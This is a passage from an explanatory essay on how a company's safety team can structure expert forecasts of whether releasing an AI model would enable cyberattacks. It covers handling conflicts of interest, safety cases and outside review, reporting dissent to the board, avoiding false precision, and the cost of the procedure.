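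The team records the definitions, both rounds of estimates, the reasons and the rejected options, so that others can score the forecasts later. One year of outcomes will provide little evidence about whose estimate is better. A year without a qualifying attack would favour the insider's estimate over the specialist's by a ratio of only 1.5, while a year with an attack would favour the specialist's by nearly 7. The team therefore also records forecasts of smaller losses and of how many criminal groups investigators will find to be using the model. If the company adds safeguards, the judges need to make new forecasts for the model it releases.

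### Conflicts of interest, deadlines and dissent

The insider gave the lowest estimate and may own shares in the company. The low estimate could reflect that conflict of interest, or the fact that the insider knows the model best. To address the conflict, the company can ensure that no judge's pay depends on the release, and report the result with and without its own staff's estimates. Outside specialists who hope for more work from the company also have a conflict, so their fee and contract should not depend on their answer.

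A safety case, the structured argument that some developers now write before release, can suffer from the same pressures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a small part of a cyber safety case, made up of seven components that all had to hold. Assuming the components were independent, 95% confidence in each would give only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. Reaching 95% for the conclusion would take 99.3% for each component. The safety team's estimate similarly depends on several claims, such as that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the safeguards will work outside the laboratory.

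Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism. In the first, the people who wrote the case look for its weaknesses, for instance by imagining that it has failed and asking why. In the second, colleagues who did not work on it look for more, and in the third, outsiders such as testing organisations or government agencies do the same. The writers revise the case after each round and record any doubts they can't resolve. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch.

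They compare this arrangement to a trial, where the biases of the defence and prosecution largely cancel out. The comparison is less reassuring inside a company, where the executive who hears both sides may also want to release the model. Touzet and colleagues describe a stronger separation, in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the risk model, and regulators compare the result with limits they have already set.

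The safety team should give the board the specialist's estimate and the reasons for it, in the specialist's own words, even if the other judges remain unconvinced. If the board saw only "17%", it would not know that one judge thought the release would make a qualifying attack seven times as likely.

Deadlines can weaken all these protections. One item on Barrett and colleagues' checklist is whether a team has allowed enough time, based on how long similar work has taken. The company could agree beforehand to postpone the release if the review is unfinished on the planned date. Without such a rule, the people who raise the most doubts will be under the most pressure to drop them.

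### False precision and lost time

The team should tell the board that the three judges' estimates run from about 5% to 36%, with a mean near 17%, and that the result depends heavily on the baseline. A modest change in the baseline moves the result by several points, so reporting it to a decimal place would overstate its precision and could lead the board to mistake a figure based on three guesses for a measurement.

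If the team left out the numbers, its judgement would still rely on guesses, but readers couldn't see them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast of a tenfold rise. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but concluded that trying to can improve a safety case. They based this on one worked example, which doesn't show that companies that use numbers make better decisions.

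The procedure also takes people away from other safety work. For their one scenario, Murray, Quarks and colleagues needed each expert to give up to 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for every one. The team can finish some of the work before a model is ready, including the baseline, the limit and the 40 profiles. Koessler and colleagues' main recommendation is to use risk estimates to decide which test results should trigger which safeguards, and then rely mostly on the tests. A company that did this would repeat the full procedure only when the tests or the threat had changed.

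A critic might add that few of these steps have been shown to work on AI risk. The evidence for private estimates and discussion comes mainly from political and economic forecasting, and the evidence for performance weights comes from panels on subjects such as volcanoes and pipelines. The evidence for policy capturing comes from studies of doctors, weather forecasters and other professionals. The case for setting limits in advance rests on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the case for outside challengers rests largely on practitioners' reports. Splitting the question and using a structured panel have been tried on AI-enabled cyberattacks, but the trial showed only that experts can produce such estimates. Nobody has yet compared the estimates with real attacks.

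If the team had only a week, it could drop the seed questions and the 40 profiles and use equal weights. It should still fix the event, the limit and the pooling rule first, collect the estimates privately, and ask someone outside the company to look for mistakes. Those steps take little time, and they make it harder for anyone to adjust the method to get the answer they want.
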